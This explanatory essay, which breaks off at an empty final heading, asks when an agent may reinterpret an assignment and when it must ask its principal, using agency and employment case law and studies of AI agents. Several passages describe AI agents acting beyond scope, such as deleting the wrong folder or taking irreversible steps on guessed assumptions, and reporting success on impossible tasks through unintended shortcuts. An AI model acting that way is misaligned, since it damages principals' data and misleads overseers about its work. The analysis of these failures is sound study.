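# When an agent may reinterpret its assignment and when it should return to its principal

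## What does it mean to reinterpret an assignment?

Delegation means having someone else act on one's behalf and instructions. A client delegates to a lawyer, an employer to an employee and, lately, a computer user to an AI system that can run commands and edit files. No instruction can cover every case, so whoever carries it out will at some point have to choose between working out what the other person wanted and asking them. Agency law, employment law and military command each have rules for that choice. Courts face a version of this choice when a case falls outside what a statute's drafters foresaw, and decision theory offers a way to calculate when a question is worth asking.

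### Principal, agent, assignment and scope

The principal is the person or body that an agent acts for and that may instruct it. The agent may be a person or an AI system. Both terms come from the law. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, agency arises when one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and "subject to the principal's control", and the other consents. A legal agent can also change the principal's legal position, according to a summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), because a contract the agent signs binds the principal. An AI system does not fit the Restatement's definition as it stands, because the definition covers only persons who consent. But the system still acts for someone else who may direct it, and these are the features that matter for interpreting instructions.

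*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an AI agent as a system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The language model only proposes actions. The software around it, called the harness, runs each action, returns the result and supplies the context for the next step. The harness also provides the model's channel to the user, so whether an agent asks a question depends partly on this software, not just on how well the model reads English.

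An assignment is the task as the principal gives it, including a goal, the facts it assumes, and the limits on how the agent may do the work. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on incomplete instructions, divides tasks in nearly the same way, then blurs or removes one part at a time. In a file-counting task, it blurs the goal by replacing a request for an exact line count with a request for a suitable summary. In a sales report task, it leaves out which source of figures is authoritative, a fact the agent needs. In a scheduling task, it removes a limit, the ban on using protected material.

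Scope means the actions, objects and side effects that the principal has authorised. Principals rarely spell it out in full, so the agent has to infer the rest. An agent can exceed its scope in two ways, which *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores separately. It can act on the wrong object, for instance by deleting a colleague's folder, or it can use a broader or more destructive operation on the right object than the task needs.

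### One instruction read both ways

Suppose a principal tells an agent to "delete the old backups before tonight's migration", which will move a system's data to a new server. The agent finds two sets of files on the disk that fit the description. One set contains backups from last year. The other is recent, but it contains backups of the old server, which the migration will replace. The principal has not said which set to delete and may not know that there are two.

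An agent interprets an instruction when it chooses among the meanings the words could have in order to carry it out. For example, an agent told to delete old copies might delete last year's. It may have picked the wrong set, but it could defend its choice from the words alone, since "old" can mean "from last year".

An agent reinterprets an instruction when it replaces what the instruction says about the goal, object or limits with what it takes the principal to want. Suppose the instruction is "delete the old backups before tonight's migration." The agent might conclude that the principal must be short of disk space, leave both sets of backups alone and delete a folder of large log files. Or it might conclude that nobody sensible throws away backups just before a migration, and postpone the deletion until the morning after. Either course might please the principal, but both are reinterpretations,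 because the instruction cannot mean deleting the logs or waiting until tomorrow.

An agent may consider the purpose of the deletion to choose which set to delete, whether it is interpreting or reinterpreting its assignment. It is reinterpreting if the resulting action no longer falls under the words of the assignment, though some cases are borderline. Reinterpretation is sometimes right. A guard ordered to keep a door locked, for example, should open it in a fire. But reinterpretation needs stronger justification than interpretation, because the agent is overturning something the principal had decided rather than settling something the principal left open.

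### Where instructions run out

An underspecified instruction, as Ji and colleagues use the term, doesn't tell the agent enough to be sure which operation the principal wants, on which object, or how far the agent may go. Such instructions account for many of the problems, but a complete instruction can also fail because the facts have changed or the principal made a mistake. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight situations in which an AI agent should hold back, and *Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) sorts faulty requests into four types. The table draws on both papers, with their categories broadened to cover human agents too.

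| Kind of gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity: the words bear more than one meaning | "Clean up my Gmail" could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe. |
| Silence: the principal left out something the agent needs | "Set an alarm to wake me up", with no time. |
| Changed facts: the world no longer matches the assignment | The principal wants a reminder for the 2 pm meeting, which has moved to 3 pm. |
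| Apparent mistake: the principal seems to have made a slip | The email address for a login has two letters swapped. |
| Conflict between instructions: the agent cannot obey both | A standing rule forbids deletions in the finance folder, and today's request is to empty it. |
| A task that cannot be done as stated | The principal wants a chat message sent, and the agent has only email. |

The most common fault in an assignment is probably that it leaves something out. Wang and colleagues had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 online services and then examined the faulty ones: 56.0% lacked key information, 17.3% contained errors, 15.3% went beyond what the tools could do and 11.3% could refer to more than one thing. These shares are rough because the volunteers wrote the requests on instruction, one for each service. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026)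 found a similar pattern in logs from three junior researchers who used an AI research agent for two weeks. When the researchers rewrote a question after seeing an answer, the final version contained information missing from the first in 176 of 203 cases, most often a boundary such as a period or a place. Wen and colleagues chose junior researchers partly because newcomers may not know a field well enough to ask a precise question. Asking such a principal for clarification may not resolve the gap, because the principal may not have an answer ready.

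The categories overlap. Liu and colleagues give an example of conflicting constraints in which a user is going to Paris on 20 April and wants a flight that departs from Paris that day. A travel clerk would more likely assume that the user said "from" but meant "to". The label matters because it suggests how to respond. A true conflict needs an answer from the principal, whereas many people would quietly correct an obvious slip, which is already a small reinterpretation.

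Some cases look like gaps in the assignment but leave the agent with nothing to ask its principal. Liu and colleagues deliberately exclude two kinds. In the first, the principal overrides a rule with an unusual but coherent instruction, such as "ignore the usual policy and send anyway". In the second, a tool is broken but the agent has a safe substitute.

Many gaps in an assignment are not visible at first reading. A request to clean up a temporary folder seems clear until the agent opens the folder and finds files labeled "CRITICAL – DO NOT DELETE". Likewise, "the old backups" sounds definite until the agent lists the disk. So an agent cannot decide once, at the start, whether it has understood the assignment.

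An impossible task has no valid solution, so any report of success must come from an unintended shortcut, as *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out. The agent has changed the goal or broken a limit, and has presented the result as if it completed the original task.

### What the agent can do

Once it has noticed a gap, an agent has six main options. For the backups they look like this:

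- Follow the words. Both sets are "old backups", so the agent deletes both.
- Act on the best reading. It decides which set the principal more probably meant and deletes that one.
- Act and report. It does the same and tells the principal which set it deleted, and why.
- Take a reversible step. It moves both sets to another disk, out of the way of the migration, and deletes nothing yet.
- Ask and wait. It tells the principal that there are two sets, asks which to delete, and leaves both alone until the answer comes.
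- Stop. It gives up the deletion and says so.

Deleting the files as instructed is the most destructive option on the list, even though following an instruction literally seems modest. Reporting afterwards lets the principal discover a mistake, which helps when the principal can undo it, but a report does not restore a deleted file. Moving the files instead is reversible and leaves time to correct a mistake, but it departs from the instruction to delete them. If the principal wanted the files gone because they held customers' personal data, that data still exists in a place the principal does not know about.

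Only asking and waiting counts as escalation in the strict sense. The agent returns a decision to the principal and holds back the affected action until it gets an answer. It may carry on with work the answer cannot affect, such as preparing the new server. Asking while the deletion is already running does not count, and neither does falling silent. In their scoring, Liu and colleagues credit an agent with holding back only if it explicitly refuses or asks and has taken none of the critical actions. Ji and colleagues separately identify deferring, in which the agent ends with a plan or a dry run and puts no clear question to anyone. The principal may find this hard to distinguish from an unfinished job.

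When there is a deadline, waiting for the principal to answer can decide the matter by default. If the principal has gone to bed and the migration starts at midnight, it will start before the principal answers.

An agent can choose among the six options only if it has noticed the gap. An agent that finds the first set, deletes it and looks no further has not considered any of them. Wen and colleagues found that research agents often fail to notice that a request is incomplete.

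### Missed and needless escalation

A missed escalation occurs when an agent acts without asking its principal but should have asked, and a needless escalation occurs when it asks about something it should have decided itself. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study of users' complaints on Reddit, calls these under-escalation and over-escalation. It uses the first term only for consequential or hard-to-reverse actions, which is sensible because few people want an agent to ask about every file name.

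An agent with no good reason to choose one set of backups over another should ask before deleting either, even if its guess would turn out to be right. If it keeps guessing, it will eventually delete the wrong set. *EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026) therefore separates correct results based on information the agent obtained from correct results based on a guess. The agent should also ask before it does anything irreversible. If it cancels a flight, discovers that no replacement exists, and only then consults the traveller, it has asked too late because, as *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) puts it, the agent "has already committed irreversible actions based on wrong assumptions".

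Reducing one of the two errors increases the other because one setting governs both. Suppose an agent assigns a confidence level to its reading of each instruction and asks whenever that level falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the agent ask in more cases where its reading was wrong, but also in more cases where it was right. Lowering it has the opposite effect. At the lowest threshold the agent never asks, so it never bothers anyone needlessly, while at the highest it never misses a necessary escalation but is useless because it asks about every instruction.

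Liu and colleagues test this trade-off with paired tasks. The agent should act in one version and hold back in the other, which differs by a single change. It scores only if it gets both right, so always acting and always refusing both score zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts at random with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds one quarter. The trade-off also appears when developers try to fix the problem by telling a model to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that prompting alone produced models that asked on every query or asked too vaguely to recover the missing information.

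An agent can reduce both errors only by getting better at telling clear cases from unclear ones. Calibration, the match between how sure an agent is and how often it is right, is part of this skill but not all of it. An agent that is 70% sure of everything and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it can't use its confidence to decide when to ask. How sure an agent should be before proceeding without asking is a separate question, which depends on how much harm each error would do.

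Needless questions may also make people less careful with the necessary ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent. Once per session, Anthropic replaced an ordinary permission prompt with one for a plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for fewer prompts, and the comparison is loose because a request for permission differs from a question about what an assignment means. But people do still seem to read some questions, since the company's usage data show that users reject 39% of the agent's plans and only 3% of its individual permission requests.

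### Why the question became pressing for AI

AI agents now work for long stretches, with real permissions and little review. Most turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. By August 2026, Anthropic was describing its models as practical to leave running for hours and had replaced user approval with an automated check as the default. Users had been approving 97% of the prompts. An automated check can block a destructive command, but it cannot find out which backups the principal meant if the principal never said. Users delegate work in short, high-level requests, which, as Mittal and colleagues observe, leave the agent considerable discretion about how to do it. The usual measures of progress reveal little about how agents use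 that discretion. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a widely cited series of measurements by an AI evaluation group, are self-contained and well specified by design, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and on things nobody wrote down.

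## When must an agent at law ask before acting?

Agency law has no general rule that an agent must ask whenever it is unsure. The issue usually arises after the agent has guessed wrong and somebody has to bear the loss. A court considers whether the agent reasonably believed the principal wanted the act done, and whether it was reasonable to rely on that belief without checking. Courts developed these rules for people and companies, though some scholars have proposed extending them to AI systems.

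### What the agent may assume

Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent has actual authority to take an action if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to. That belief must rest on what the principal has said or done, so the agent's own view that the action is a good idea is not enough.

Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* reprints with examples, sets the limits of that belief. The agent may do whatever the principal's words state or imply, along with acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". An agent driving a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a games console. Even a short message can imply considerable authority. In 1916 the London merchant Samuel Weiss cabled his agent in the East, Gordon Bonas, "Oil forty-eight, arrange fibre first", meaning that Bonas should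 get a delayed shipment of bristle fibre moving before he dealt with some coconut oil. Bonas promised to pay the seller's extra freight. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al*, decided in Ceylon in 1921, Chief Justice Bertram held that Bonas had authority to make any reasonable arrangement for the shipment, so Weiss was liable for that promise.

An agent interprets an instruction first by what it knows about the principal, so if it knows the principal uses a word in an unusual sense, that sense governs. Otherwise, it must read the words as a reasonable person in its position would, taking into account the context, the facts it has notice of and its duty of loyalty. For example, an agent told to delete "the old backups" may find two sets of files. If it knows from earlier jobs that this principal always means last year's files, it doesn't need to ask. Without that history, it must read the phrase as a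 reasonable person who had seen both sets would.

The agent may also infer what the principal is trying to achieve, but the inference must fit what the principal has communicated. An inferred purpose can therefore help the agent decide how to carry out an order, but it is a poor reason to drop the order.

These tests apply when the agent decides how to act, which may be long after the principal gave the instruction. Under section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. Suppose a principal tells an agent to buy a particular warehouse, and it burns down the night before the sale. The agent should realise that the principal no longer wants it. But the agent has no authority to buy the warehouse next door instead, however obvious a substitute it looks, and has to go back to the principal.

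Section 8.09 requires an agent to act only within its actual authority and to comply with the principal's lawful instructions about the work. Section 8.11 requires the agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts it knows or should know, if it has reason to think the principal would want them or if they are material to its duties. The agent need not do so where that would breach a superior duty to someone else, such as a duty of confidence. Section 8.11 does not require the agent to stop work while it waits for a reply. But an agent that finds two sets of backups and reports this before deleting either has more or less asked the principal which to delete.

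An agent has less reason to assume it has authority when an act would have serious consequences for the principal. In *Hamilton v Dixon*, an 1873 Scottish case about an alleged obligation to deliver pig iron, Lord Justice Clerk Moncrieff held that an agent needs "direct and immediate sanction" to give away the employer's goods. In a subtler example from the Restatement, included in Open Casebook, a photographer authorises a business manager to endorse and deposit cheques, and the manager understands that she may not make other agreements. A magazine then sends a cheque with a term printed on the back that releases all claims against the magazine if the cheque is endorsed. The manager does not believe that she may give up claims, so she has no actual authority to do so, even though endorsing cheques is part of her job. An agent that checked only whether it was allowed to perform this type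 of action would miss the problem.

### Wishes and interests

In *Defining agency and its scope*, Deborah DeMott (2015) describes an agent as an extension of the principal, whereas fiduciaries such as trustees act as substitutes and serve the beneficiary's best interests. DeMott led the drafting of the Restatement as its Reporter, and her account explains why section 2.02 refers to the agent's understanding when it acts.

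Her argument starts from the principal's control over the agent. The principal can send new instructions at any point, and the agent's acts bind the principal directly. An agent that followed its own view of the principal's interests would commit the principal to things the principal did not want and could have prevented. The agent must therefore interpret its instructions as it reasonably believes the principal would want at that moment.

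Suppose the owner of a painting tells an agent to sell it at this month's auction, but the agent is convinced that it would fetch more next year. The agent should say so, then sell now if the owner still wants to. A trustee holding the same painting for a child would have to decide for itself when to sell. Because an agent must follow its principal's present wishes, it also cannot rely on the literal wording of earlier instructions when it knows the principal has had a change of mind.

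This distinction is hard to apply because an agent can only infer its principal's wishes, and may easily assume that the principal wants what is good for them. An agent that stands to gain has a further reason to read its instructions in its own favor, and in that case the law requires specific consent. DeMott explains that a broad grant of authority can bind a principal to later contracts that the principal would rather not have made, but it does not excuse disloyalty. The principal must consent to the particular disloyal act or to a foreseeable type of act, after the agent has disclosed the material facts.

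A bank must promptly carry out a clear and authorised instruction from its principal, the customer, even if the payment is unwise. Lord Leggatt (2023) affirmed this rule for a unanimous Supreme Court in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*. In 2018 fraudsters posing as investigators had persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to send £700,000 from her Barclays account to the United Arab Emirates. The bank telephoned her before each of the two payments, and she confirmed both. She later argued that the bank had a duty to hold back if it had reasonable grounds for believing that someone was defrauding her. Lord Leggatt rejected that argument and left it to regulators and Parliament to decide whether banks should reimburse victims.

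Refusing to act can itself be a breach, even when the agent refuses out of caution. Leggatt cites a New Zealand case in which Westpac declined to make a payment because it believed that paying would assist a breach of trust. There was no evidence of wrongdoing, and the Supreme Court held that a reasonable belief was no defence.

Banks are an extreme case because they make enormous numbers of payments and do not normally advise on them. A solicitor who saw a client about to send her savings to a fraudster would ordinarily have to warn her, but the warning would be advice, and the client would still decide whether to send the money.

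### Orders with two meanings

The leading English case on ambiguous orders began in the 1860s, when Joseph Livingston, a merchant in England, wrote to a firm of commission agents in Mauritius to order 500 tons of sugar within a price limit. He added that fifty tons more or less would not matter if it helped them find a suitable vessel. The agents could get only about 400 tons at his price and shipped that, but Livingston refused it. He read his letter as an order for a single cargo of about 500 tons, while the agents had read it as an order for as much as they could buy, up to that amount.

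The House of Lords in *Ireland v Livingston* (1872) decided for the agents, who had lost in the court below. Lord Chelmsford reasoned that if an order has two possible meanings and the agent honestly adopts one, the principal cannot disown the result by saying he meant the other, because he should have written the order more clearly.

Mr Justice Devlin applied the same rule to a bank in *Midland Bank, Ltd. v. Seymour* (1955). A customer had told the bank to pay against documents "evidencing shipment" of certain goods. The bill of lading, which is the carrier's receipt, did not fully describe the goods, but the documents together did. Devlin held that an agent is not in default if it adopts a reasonable meaning, even if a court would later think the other meaning better supported.

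Paula Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that someone who chooses to work through an agent takes the benefits and should bear the foreseeable consequences. On this view, the principal should pay when an agent misreads a loosely worded letter, because such mistakes are foreseeable. The argument is less persuasive if the agent noticed the problem and could easily have cleared it up.

The Court of Appeal considered when an agent may rely on its own reading of ambiguous instructions in *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983). Indian buyers had bought cloves from sellers in Singapore using a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay against the right documents. The buyers then heard that the ship and cargo were lost, and obtained an Indian injunction to stop their bank from paying. European Asian Bank claimed under the credit, relying in part on its own interpretation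 of the document. Lord Justice Robert Goff said that the protection in *Ireland v Livingston* applied "only in very limited circumstances" and that the agent must have acted reasonably in relying on its interpretation. He said an agent can normally expect to act on its instructions without checking first. But if the ambiguity is obvious from the document itself, it may well be right to ask the principal "if time permits", especially with modern communications.

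The two decisions are consistent because Chelmsford considered whether the words could bear the agent's meaning, while Goff considered whether the agent should have acted on that meaning without asking. An agent needs to pass both tests. In *Cooper v National Westminster Bank Plc*, Judge Richard Seymour (2009) adopted a summary by Mr Justice Toulson, who had said the critical question was whether the agent "behaved reasonably in acting upon that interpretation".

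How quickly an agent can reach its principal also matters. Mauritius had no telegraph link to Britain in the 1860s, so a question would have taken weeks to arrive and weeks more to answer, while the price of sugar moved. A bank in the 1980s could send a telex. The same standard requires agents to ask more often as asking gets easier, and an agent that can message its principal in a second can rarely justify not asking if the principal is likely to reply in time.

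*Cooper* is an example of an agent failing this test. NatWest had issued David Cooper a draft, a kind of bank cheque, for €213,327, but kept it in safe-keeping at his branch instead of posting it to him. In July 2003 his solicitors asked the bank to confirm that "the full amount" was in his account, with interest. "The full amount" could have meant the current value of the euros, by then £148,992, or the £135,040 he had paid for them. The bank chose the lower figure, added £2,500 for interest and goodwill, and ended up £11,452 better off than if Cooper had collected the draft. Staff had noticed both the ambiguity and the profit, and they consulted several levels of management and took legal advice, but nobody asked Cooper what he wanted. Judge Seymour thought that the "obviously correct advice" was to seek clarification from him.

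Judges can disagree about whether a problem was visible enough to require the agent to ask. In a 1926 case that Leggatt recounts, a customer named Hilton telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have suspected a slip and asked. The House of Lords found that the bank had not breached its duty to take care, though it did not question the duty itself.

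The court in *Majeed* was generous to the agent. The principal had telegraphed him to get a seller to renew an expired offer. The agent thought he was also supposed to accept the renewed offer, and did so. The court held the principal to the contract. Asking for an offer and accepting one are different acts, so the agent came close to reinterpreting his assignment, but the court treated what he did as an honest reading of ambiguous words. The ruling also protected the seller, who had dealt with the agent in good faith.

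The American Law Institute's previous Restatement, from 1958, dealt with ambiguous instructions by allocating the risk of misreading them. An agent with no notice of an ambiguity had authority to act on its reasonable understanding, even if that turned out to be wrong. An agent that should have realised the order was ambiguous had authority, except in emergencies, only to do what the principal actually meant, so it guessed at its own risk. This is more lenient than requiring the agent to ask, because an agent that guesses right has acted with authority. Courts rarely hear about correct guesses because they leave nobody with a loss to sue over.

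### How much doubt is enough

The most detailed discussion of how much doubt should stop an agent comes from fraud cases in which a company's representative gives its bank a dishonest instruction. In *Quincecare*, decided in 1988, a company chairman had the bank transfer loan money that he then stole. Mr Justice Steyn held that a banker must not carry out an order while "put on inquiry", meaning that the banker has reasonable grounds, though not necessarily proof, for believing that the order is an attempt to misappropriate the company's funds. He chose this standard as a compromise, because too strict a duty would hinder ordinary banking and too lax a duty would help fraudsters. He found that nothing had put the bank on inquiry.

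The Court of Appeal considered a similar problem a year later, in a case about a solicitor who gambled with his firm's client money. Lord Justice Parker said the test was whether a reasonable banker would see "a serious or real possibility, albeit not amounting to a probability" of fraud. So a bank may have to ask even when it thinks the instruction is probably genuine. But the trial judge had accepted that mere suspicion or unease was not enough, and that a bank does not have to act as "an amateur detective". Lord Justice May expected that, given the volume of cheques, a bank would rarely need to hold one back.

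In *Philipp*, Leggatt explained these decisions in terms of authority. A representative who is robbing the company is not giving the company's instructions, and the bank inquires to find out whether the customer authorised the payment. According to *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026), an article on banking law, the Court of Appeal has since confirmed that someone dealing with an agent needs to inquire only if there is reason to believe that the agent lacks authority.

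### When the principal cannot be reached

An emergency can give an agent powers that the principal never granted. English lawyers call this agency of necessity, and many of the early cases involved ships' masters who had to sell cargo or borrow money for repairs far from home. The agent must show that it could not get instructions in time, that the action was reasonably necessary, and that it acted in good faith for the principal's benefit.

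The outcome of *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921) depended on whether the agent could have got instructions. The railway company was carrying tomatoes from Jersey to London via Weymouth. Bad weather delayed the ship, and then a strike held up the unloading. Some of the tomatoes were going bad, so the company's staff sold the load locally without contacting the owner. The Court of Appeal held the company liable because it could have told the owner about the delay and asked what to do. The risk of the tomatoes rotting did not excuse it from trying. The staff may well have been right that the tomatoes would not survive the journey, but the owner had the right to decide what to do with them.

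A principal who can be reached may still fail to answer. In *The Winson* (1982), a ship carrying wheat to India ran aground in the South China Sea, and salvors took part of the cargo to Manila. They told the owner, received no instructions about storage, and put the wheat in warehouses to keep it from spoiling. The House of Lords held that the owner had to repay the cost despite not having responded. Lord Diplock distinguished this right to repayment from the power to make contracts on an owner's behalf. Because the salvors already had the wheat in their care, they had a duty to look after it and could recover what they reasonably spent doing so.

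A principal's silence alone does not create an emergency, though. In *Sachs v Miklos* (1948), a man had let an acquaintance store furniture in his house for free. Years later he wanted the space, wrote twice without getting a reply, and sold the furniture. The Court of Appeal held that he had no right to sell it, because the furniture was in no danger and he only needed the room. In *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock* (1924), London fur dealers sold skins belonging to a customer in Romania, whom they could not contact because of the First World War. The judge ruled against them because the skins could have stayed in storage and because he did not believe the dealers had sold them for the customer's benefit.

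If the principal who wants the old backups removed is asleep until after the migration, the agent cannot get an answer in time, so it meets the condition that the railway failed to meet. But if the agent could move both sets of backups to another disk, it would still struggle to show that it had to delete anything.

### Approval after the event

A principal who learns of an unauthorised act may accept it, which is called ratification. The law then treats the act as though the agent had been authorised when it acted. Ratification lets the principal keep a good bargain without the parties having to make the contract again.

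Ratification is weak evidence that the agent was right to act. It is needed only where authority was missing or in doubt, and a principal can have many reasons for it. In *Majeed*, the principal at first repudiated a purchase that his agent had made. The seller insisted on the contract, and the agent then took delivery of some of the goods and shipped them to the principal, who dealt with them and accounted to the seller at the contract price. The court treated that as ratification. A principal who has objected to a purchase may still sell the goods once they are on the way, because he prefers that to a dispute.

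Under the 1958 Restatement, a principal who approved a transaction generally gave up any claim against the agent, unless the principal had been forced to approve it to protect its own interests or had approved it because the agent misrepresented the facts. Ratification also requires knowledge of the material facts, so approval based on an incomplete report may not count.

A principal can refuse to honour an unauthorised contract, but has no such choice after an irreversible act such as a deletion. An agent that took every accepted result as proof of its authority would learn to take larger liberties, because its principals would often be accepting what they could no longer change.

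### When nobody can give the answer

An agent whose principal has died cannot ask, and generally may not continue. Under the American Law Institute's rules, the agent's actual authority ends once the agent has notice of the death. Permanent loss of mental capacity has much the same effect, although a written power of attorney can provide for the authority to continue. The agent may then face decisions that only the principal could have approved. *Hamilton v Dixon*, the pig iron case, came up again in 2003 in a tax dispute over gifts that a family had made under a power of attorney from the property of a man with Alzheimer's disease.

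Trustees often cannot consult the person who instructed them. The settlor, who sets up the trust, normally gives instructions once, in the trust deed, and may have died decades before a doubt arises. English trustees can apply to the High Court for directions. In *Public Trustee v Cooper* (2001), Mr Justice Hart set out the main kinds of application. Trustees may ask whether the deed gives them power to do something, which the judge decides by interpreting it. They may have made a momentous decision, such as selling the family company, and want the court to approve it. The judge then checks that the decision is lawful, honest and one that reasonable trustees could make, but the decision remains theirs. They may also ask the court to make a decision for them, which judges agree to only for a good reason, such as deadlock or a conflict of interest.

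Applying to court is slow and expensive, and the costs usually come out of the trust fund, so trustees do not apply over every doubt. But since *Re Beddoe* (1893), trustees who plan to sue or defend a claim have usually asked for the court's approval first, because if they go ahead without it and lose, they may have to pay the costs themselves.

Courts can also change what the settlor wrote. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most US states have adopted in some form, allows this if, because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, the change would further the trust's purposes. The judge must follow the settlor's probable intention as far as practicable. Trustees normally cannot make such a change on their own, even if they are sure what the settlor would have wanted. They have to ask a judge, and the beneficiaries can argue in court that the trustees are wrong.

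## What do employees and professionals owe beyond literal obedience?

A trustee with a doubt may have to go to court, but an employee can usually ask the manager who gave the order. Employees therefore have less excuse for guessing. Obeying the order may not be enough, however. The Singapore Academy of Law's *From Servant to Employee* (2001) recounts that in 1911 *Halsbury's Laws of England* listed obeying a master's lawful orders and serving him faithfully as separate duties. The two usually call for the same conduct, but they differed in 1972, when British railway workers used their employer's rule book to disrupt the trains.

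### Working to rule

In *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*, the Court of Appeal held that railway workers were breaking their contracts by following their unions' instructions to work to rule and to refuse overtime, Sunday shifts and work on rest days. The unions had told members to take some rules with absurd literalness, such as the requirement that a driver satisfy himself that his engine was in order, and to ignore others, such as the requirement to make every effort to avoid delay. Whether this was "irregular industrial action" under a 1971 statute depended on whether the workers were in breach of contract.

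The unions argued that a man who follows his employer's rules can hardly be in breach of contract. All three judges rejected this argument, on different grounds.

Lord Denning gave two reasons for concluding that the workers had broken their contracts. First, they had misread the rules, which an employee must fit together sensibly and read in line with "the usual course of dealing" and past practice. A driver who takes far too long over his engine is acting on an unreasonable reading of the rule. Second, the workers had set out to wreck the service, and he thought employees who do that break their contracts even by acts that would otherwise be lawful. He accepted that "I am only obeying the rule book" would be a fair answer from someone acting in good faith.

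Lord Justice Buckley relied on an implied term that employees must serve their employer faithfully. Because an employment contract is made for a commercial purpose, a party who wilfully defeats that purpose breaches the contract even if he follows its letter. The duty applies only within the terms of the contract, so the employer cannot use it to demand excess hours or unsafe work.

Lord Justice Roskill was more cautious about attitude. He said that in theory someone can perform a contract properly without goodwill, or break it despite honest efforts to perform. But he doubted that attitude and performance are so separate in practice, because grudging performance can easily become a breach.

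These differences matter for an honest pedant. Suppose a new driver inspects every bolt because he sincerely believes the book requires it. Denning's point about motive and Buckley's about wilfulness do not apply to him, because he has no wish to disrupt anything. Yet he has still misread the rule, and on Roskill's view good intentions do not prevent a breach. The court did not have to decide such a case, because the unions acknowledged that they meant to disrupt the railway. An employee who deletes both sets of "old backups" because the words cover both is like the driver if he thought his manager wanted that, and like the unions if he foresaw the trouble and went ahead to make a point.

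The duty of faithful service has limits. The court held that the railway workers could refuse Sunday and rest-day work, even if they meant to be obstructive, because their contracts did not require it. But they had a limited obligation to work nine-hour shifts instead of eight when rostered, so refusing that overtime was a breach. The Privy Council, which hears appeals from some British territories, took a similar view in *Burgess and others v Stevedoring Services Limited* (2002), a case about an overtime ban in a Bermudan port. It held that refusing work outside the contract is not industrial action, though obstructive performance of work within it may be. The trade union law firm Thompsons welcomed the result but found the reasoning "over-simplistic" and hard to reconcile with the law on implied terms.

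### Leaving the words without disobeying

In the railway case, people used the words of a rule against its purpose. The case does not settle how far an employee may depart from a rule's wording to serve its purpose. The legal philosopher Greenawalt (1997) takes up that question in *From the Bottom Up*, using informal instructions such as those employers give to staff and coaches give to players.

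In Greenawalt's example, a basketball team is three points ahead with twenty-four seconds left, and the coach tells the players to run out the clock without shooting. Cheryl then gets the ball, unguarded, under the basket and takes a shot she almost never misses. If she reasonably and correctly understood that the coach did not have such easy shots in mind, he would say she departed from the instruction without disobeying it. If she knew that the coach meant no shots at all, she disobeyed, even if she was sure the basket would help the team win.

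Cheryl could say that her shot served the purpose of the instruction, but that depends on how broadly one describes the purpose. The shot served the aim of winning but defeated the aim of keeping the ball away from the other team for as long as possible. An employee who appeals to the purpose of an order has often chosen one of several purposes, and it may be the one that suits what she already wanted to do. Greenawalt concludes that no single test identifies faithful performance, whether the test is what the speaker intended, what a reasonable person would understand or what the recipient thinks best. Cheryl had no time to ask the coach what the instruction was for, but most employees have time to ask whoever gave the order.

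### Obey now, grieve later

Employees who believe an order is wrong have much less freedom. The leading authority is a June 1944 arbitration award about Ford's River Rouge plant in Michigan. Ford had dismissed a union representative for telling employees not to work outside their job classifications, which had held up wartime production. The union replied that he had only answered questions and told people they were not supposed to do higher-paid work. *Le refus par un employé d'obéir à un ordre de l'employeur* (Cantin, 1980) traces the Canadian rule on disobedience to this award.

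The arbitrator, Harry Shulman, held that an employee who thinks an order is improper must normally carry it out and then file a grievance through the complaints procedure agreed by the company and union. A union official may argue with the supervisor but may not tell anyone to disregard the order. Shulman wrote that "an industrial plant is not a debating society", but he found mitigating factors and reduced the representative's penalty.

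Shulman argued that production cannot wait for a dispute to end, so someone has to decide how the work goes on in the meantime. He thought supervisors should decide because they are responsible for production. He considered this fair to employees because the grievance procedure can adequately compensate them if a supervisor abuses that authority.

That last step probably explains his exceptions. An employee need not do anything unlawful, and may refuse an improper order that involves "an unusual health hazard or other serious sacrifice". Back pay can make up for a week on the wrong machine, but not for a lost hand or a criminal record. Shulman refused to add an exception for orders that plainly violate the collective agreement, because a violation that seems plain to one side may not to the other, and neither side should be the judge.

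Arbitrators have also applied the rule outside car plants. In one of the SMART Union's *Yardmaster Department Awards*, railway workers refused to report to the Chicago Zone because they disputed their recall. The arbitrators held that they should have reported first and filed their claims afterwards, since reporting was neither dangerous nor illegal.

The rule is hard on an employee who turns out to be right. *Insubordination*, a *Washington University Law Quarterly* survey of early arbitration awards, reports that most arbitrators thought it made no difference whether the employee had read the contract correctly. One arbitrator treated an honest mistake as grounds for a lighter punishment. Cantin doubts that the two sides are equal when an employer can give orders that breach the agreement and leave the employee to seek a remedy later.

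### Disagreement and doubt

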